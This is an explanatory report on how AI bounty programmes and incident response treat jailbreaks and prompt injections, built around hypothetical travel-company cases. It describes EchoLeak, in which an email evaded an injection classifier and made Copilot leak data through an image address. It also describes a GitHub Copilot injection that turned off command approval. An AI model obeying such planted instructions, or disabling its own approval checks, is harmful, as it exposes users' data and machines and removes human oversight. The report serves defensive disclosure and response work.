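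Anthropic has two bounty programmes. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for new universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers and produce detailed answers about biological threats. Every participant works on the same questions, which makes reports easier to compare. Anthropic gives a separate email address for reporting other jailbreaks and harmful content. The security bounty covers infrastructure and code. Its policy doesn't mention prompt injection, but it does mention attacks that get around the permission box in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an injection that ran a command without permission would presumably belong there.

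Microsoft departs furthest from the split because it sorts reports by their effect. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Researchers can report harmful content through the same website by selecting "AI derived harm", but these reports don't earn a bounty. In an earlier edition of its severity scale, Microsoft rated an injection Critical if it could steal another user's data without a click and Important if the victim had to click something. If the injection only changed the model's output, Microsoft called it a content issue.

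If case D happened in Copilot, it would count as a content issue on Microsoft's scale and earn no bounty, even though a stranger's web page had taken control of the answer. Case B would earn no bounty either, because a customer who talks an assistant into an 80% discount harms the company but no other user. The travel company shouldn't copy that exclusion, since it would lose money on the discount.

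The rewards vary widely. OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, Briefly's summary of a news report. In November 2026, OpenAI announced higher rewards for security flaws. *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) reported that payouts for critical findings would quadruple but that OpenAI hadn't announced exact amounts. A day later, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) gave a maximum of nearly $172,000.

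| Programme | Highest reward |
|---|---|
| Google, AI products | $20,000, or $30,000 for particularly dangerous exploits |
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security | Nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, security | The policy gives no general scale |
| Microsoft, Copilot | $30,000 for code injection; $8,000 for manipulating the model's response |

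OpenAI's 50% threshold saves its staff from investigating attacks they can't reproduce, but it is too high for a company deciding what to fix, because an attacker can keep sending emails until one works. Someone reporting an attack should also say how many times they tried it, because an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries, and so appearing to meet the threshold.

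### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business text. The instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned Copilot, which helped them get past Microsoft's injection classifier.
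2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and put the attacker's email into its context alongside internal documents.
3. The email's instructions made Copilot write private information from those documents into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information out. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but the researchers found a way through one of Microsoft's own services.

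The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and rated it Critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers by May, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June, about five months after reporting the flaw to Microsoft. Microsoft said no customers had been affected and they didn't need to install anything.

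Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, so Microsoft could stop the attack by removing one of them, without making the model immune to injection. Closing the route through the image would block this theft however the attacker worded the email, while improving only the classifier would leave that route open to a better-worded email. Microsoft said in its public advisory that it had fixed the flaw, but didn't explain which step it blocked. Copilot runs on OpenAI's models, but Microsoft made the repair because it controls what Copilot retrieves and displays.

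Someone who finds a similar flaw now may not get a bounty. Microsoft opened its bounty programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot only to participants in a hacking event, between 17 February and 18 March 2026. The general Copilot bounty covers tests with personal accounts, not the work accounts that EchoLeak targeted. Microsoft may still pay for such a report under its standard award policy.

### An injection that turned off the approval step

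On 29 June 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant (CVE-2025-53773). By hiding instructions in source code or a web page, an attacker could get Copilot to edit a settings file so that it no longer asked the programmer before running commands. Copilot could then run the attacker's commands on the programmer's computer.

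Microsoft released an update on 12 August, 44 days after Rehberger's report, and rated the flaw Important, with a CVSS score of 7.8. The score is lower than EchoLeak's partly because the programmer had to use the agent on the planted text. But this attack could give someone control of a computer, whereas EchoLeak only exposed data. A company that sorted its repairs by score alone might leave the programmers' computers until last.

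Human approval protects a user only if the agent can't switch it off. Anthropic's security policy covers a related case, in which Claude Code users choose to accept all edits automatically and other software may then run the edited files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. In the GitHub Copilot attack, however, the user hadn't chosen to give up approval.

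### What the public can learn about a repaired jailbreak

The best public example of a comparable jailbreak comes from a challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes how Anthropic invited researchers to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the company's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic later reported that four participants had passed all eight levels of questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

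| | EchoLeak | GitHub Copilot | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifier** | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2025-53773 | No CVE entry |
| **Severity** | Critical, 9.3 | Important, 7.8 | No CVSS score; one method passed all eight levels |
| **Repair** | Microsoft changed its servers | Microsoft released an update for users to install | Anthropic has since built new classifiers, but hasn't publicly tied them to this method |
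| **Proof of closure** | Microsoft's statement | The installed version, and a repeat of the published attack | No published retest of this method |

The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because the challenge used a demonstration and no customer was waiting for a patch. But a CVE entry would still have been a poor fit, because it normally identifies a product and the versions that need repair, while a jailbreak may work on several companies' models and still work when reworded.

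CVSS scores have a similar problem. Intigriti, which runs bug bounties for other companies, argues that CVSS works for an injection that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's order, because that is an ordinary breach of confidentiality, but is unsuitable for harmful content, where the damage is to people, a company's reputation or its standing with regulators. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed jailbreak scale, which grades how much capability an attacker gains, would better suit the bomb-making instructions in case A.

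The secrecy rules also differ. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish even a resolved jailbreak without Anthropic's consent. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to agree the timing with it. The stricter rule makes sense because a jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model. But it also prevents builders from adding the attack to their own tests or checking whether it still works.

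### The order of the response

When the travel company discovers case C, it should stop more passport details from leaving before it works out which sentence in the hotel's email caused the theft. A sensible response has six steps:

1. Contain the damage by shutting off whatever the attacker is using.
2. Preserve the full context, including the hotel's email exactly as the assistant read it.
3. Classify the attack by replaying it.
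4. Notify the owner of the part that failed, and send the evidence.
5. Repair that part.
6. Retest it with the original attack and new versions of it.

Containing an injection means cutting off tools and credentials. In case C, the engineers should disconnect the email assistant from the booking system and stop it from sending messages. They should also replace any passwords or access keys it could read, because the injected instructions may have made it send those out too. Microsoft advises builders to keep secrets away from AI systems, which would leave the engineers fewer to replace. Suspending the clerk's account would do little, since the next clerk's assistant would read the same email.

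For a jailbreak, the company should restrict the account or update a classifier. In case A, suspending the customer might stop the chat from giving out bomb-making instructions, but disconnecting the refund tool wouldn't. If the chemist story is already on a public website, the company needs a filter that catches the story no matter who sends it, and it may have to limit the chat to travel questions until the filter is ready.

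The company may not know at first which attack it faces. In case D, it sees only a question about ferries and an answer about bombs. It could turn off the web reader and put a stricter filter on answers for a day, then remove whichever measure proves unnecessary. It should leave the customer's account open in the meantime.

Containment can easily destroy evidence. If an engineer deletes the hotel's email, clears the assistant's memory or rewrites the system prompt, it may be impossible to reproduce the theft. Disconnecting a tool destroys less evidence. The engineer should move the email somewhere the assistant can't read it, save the assembled context, and only then clear the memory.

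An investigator still has to run the replays described earlier after an automatic alert, because the alert's label doesn't establish whether the attack was a jailbreak or an injection. One of Microsoft's cloud alerts, rated Medium, reports a blocked "jailbreak attempt". According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*, Microsoft also uses one category, "direct prompt override", for attempts to make a system ignore either its safety policies or its system prompt. By the definitions used here, an attempt to override the safety policies could be a jailbreak, and an attempt to override the system prompt could be a direct injection.

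The notice to the owner should contain enough detail to reproduce the failure. For case A, the travel company should send its model developer the chemist story, the model version, and how many times the story and the plain request each succeeded. For case C, the company's own engineers need the list of tool calls and the permissions that let the assistant reach the passports. The legal team shouldn't wait for this report.

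The retest should match the repair. If the engineers have used ordinary code to block outgoing passport details, they can test the block with the obedient script from the test plan. They should also give the real assistant the original email and several new versions of it.

A developer that has trained its model against the chemist story can only estimate how well the training worked. If the model refuses the story in all 300 test runs, its true failure rate on that story is probably below 1%. Those runs don't show how the model will respond to a story about a quarry worker, so the developer needs to test other stories too. The travel company should then repeat the test on its own chat before closing the incident, since the chat may still be using the old model after the developer has finished a new one.

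### How misrouting leaves the fault in place

Suppose a clerk notices the theft in case C and writes in a ticket that someone "jailbroke" the assistant. The support team sends the ticket to the model developer and leaves the email assistant connected to the booking system. Ten days later, the developer replies that its model is allowed to send emails with passport details because hotels sometimes need them. The developer adds the hotel's email to its training examples and closes the ticket.

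The developer hasn't done anything wrong. But a thief who sends 20 emails a day could have sent another 200 while the travel company waited. If the developer applied a threshold like OpenAI's, it might even have rejected the report. The travel company's engineers could have ended the danger on the first day by disconnecting one tool.

In case A, the opposite mistake is to leave everything to the company's own engineers. They add a paragraph to the system prompt forbidding bomb-making instructions, even in fiction. The chemist story stops working, so they close the ticket. A week later, another customer gets the same instructions by asking for a play about a quarry worker, and the engineers add another sentence to the prompt to cover plays.

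The longer prompt may be a reasonable stopgap, but it doesn't improve the model's trained refusals. The developer never receives the chemist story, so every other application that uses the model remains exposed. The longer prompt may also make the model refuse customers who ask whether they can pack bath bombs.

The new paragraph also makes the next incident harder to classify. The customer who asks for the play has now overridden both an instruction in the system prompt and a limit the model learned in training. An engineer who notices only the broken instruction may send the ticket back to the team that keeps adding to the prompt. Running the same request without the system prompt would show that the model's developer still needs to fix the refusal.

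### When both owners have to act

If an attack gets past a trained limit and also exploits a weakness in the application, the model developer and the travel company both need to fix something. Case D is the clearest example. A jailbreak typed by a customer can also require two fixes, for instance if it makes a coding agent write malicious software and run it. The agent's builder should then restrict what the agent can run, whatever the model developer does about the model's failure to refuse.

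The company that runs the application should normally coordinate these repairs, since it has the logs and can switch the feature off. At the travel company, the head of product security could coordinate the repairs in case D. They would tell the developer about the jailbreak, have the engineers repair the web reader, and tell the chat manager when it is safe to turn the reader back on.

The model developer should take over part of the coordination when the same jailbreak affects many customers. The travel company can't warn the developer's other customers because it doesn't know who they are, and it shouldn't publish the chemist story while it still works on their chats. The developer can send these customers a temporary filter, tell them when a repaired model is available, and leave them to test it in their own applications.

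Bounty programmes sometimes leave this coordination to the person who found the flaw. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. An earlier Anthropic disclosure policy asked anyone whose finding affected several AI services to report it to each of them. Anthropic closed that programme in May and moved its reports to the security bounty (Anthropic, 2026). A professional researcher may manage this coordination, but a customer who receives bomb-making instructions from a travel chat can't tell whether the model or the web reader failed.

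The travel company should therefore accept every kind of report at one address and sort them itself. It will probably receive many bad ones. In ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026), Google explains that it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October because most of the automated submissions were invalid. The travel company could ask for the time of the conversation and a copy of what the customer typed to help it find the matching log. It could require a repeatable demonstration before paying a reward, but it should still check the log when a frightened customer can't provide one.
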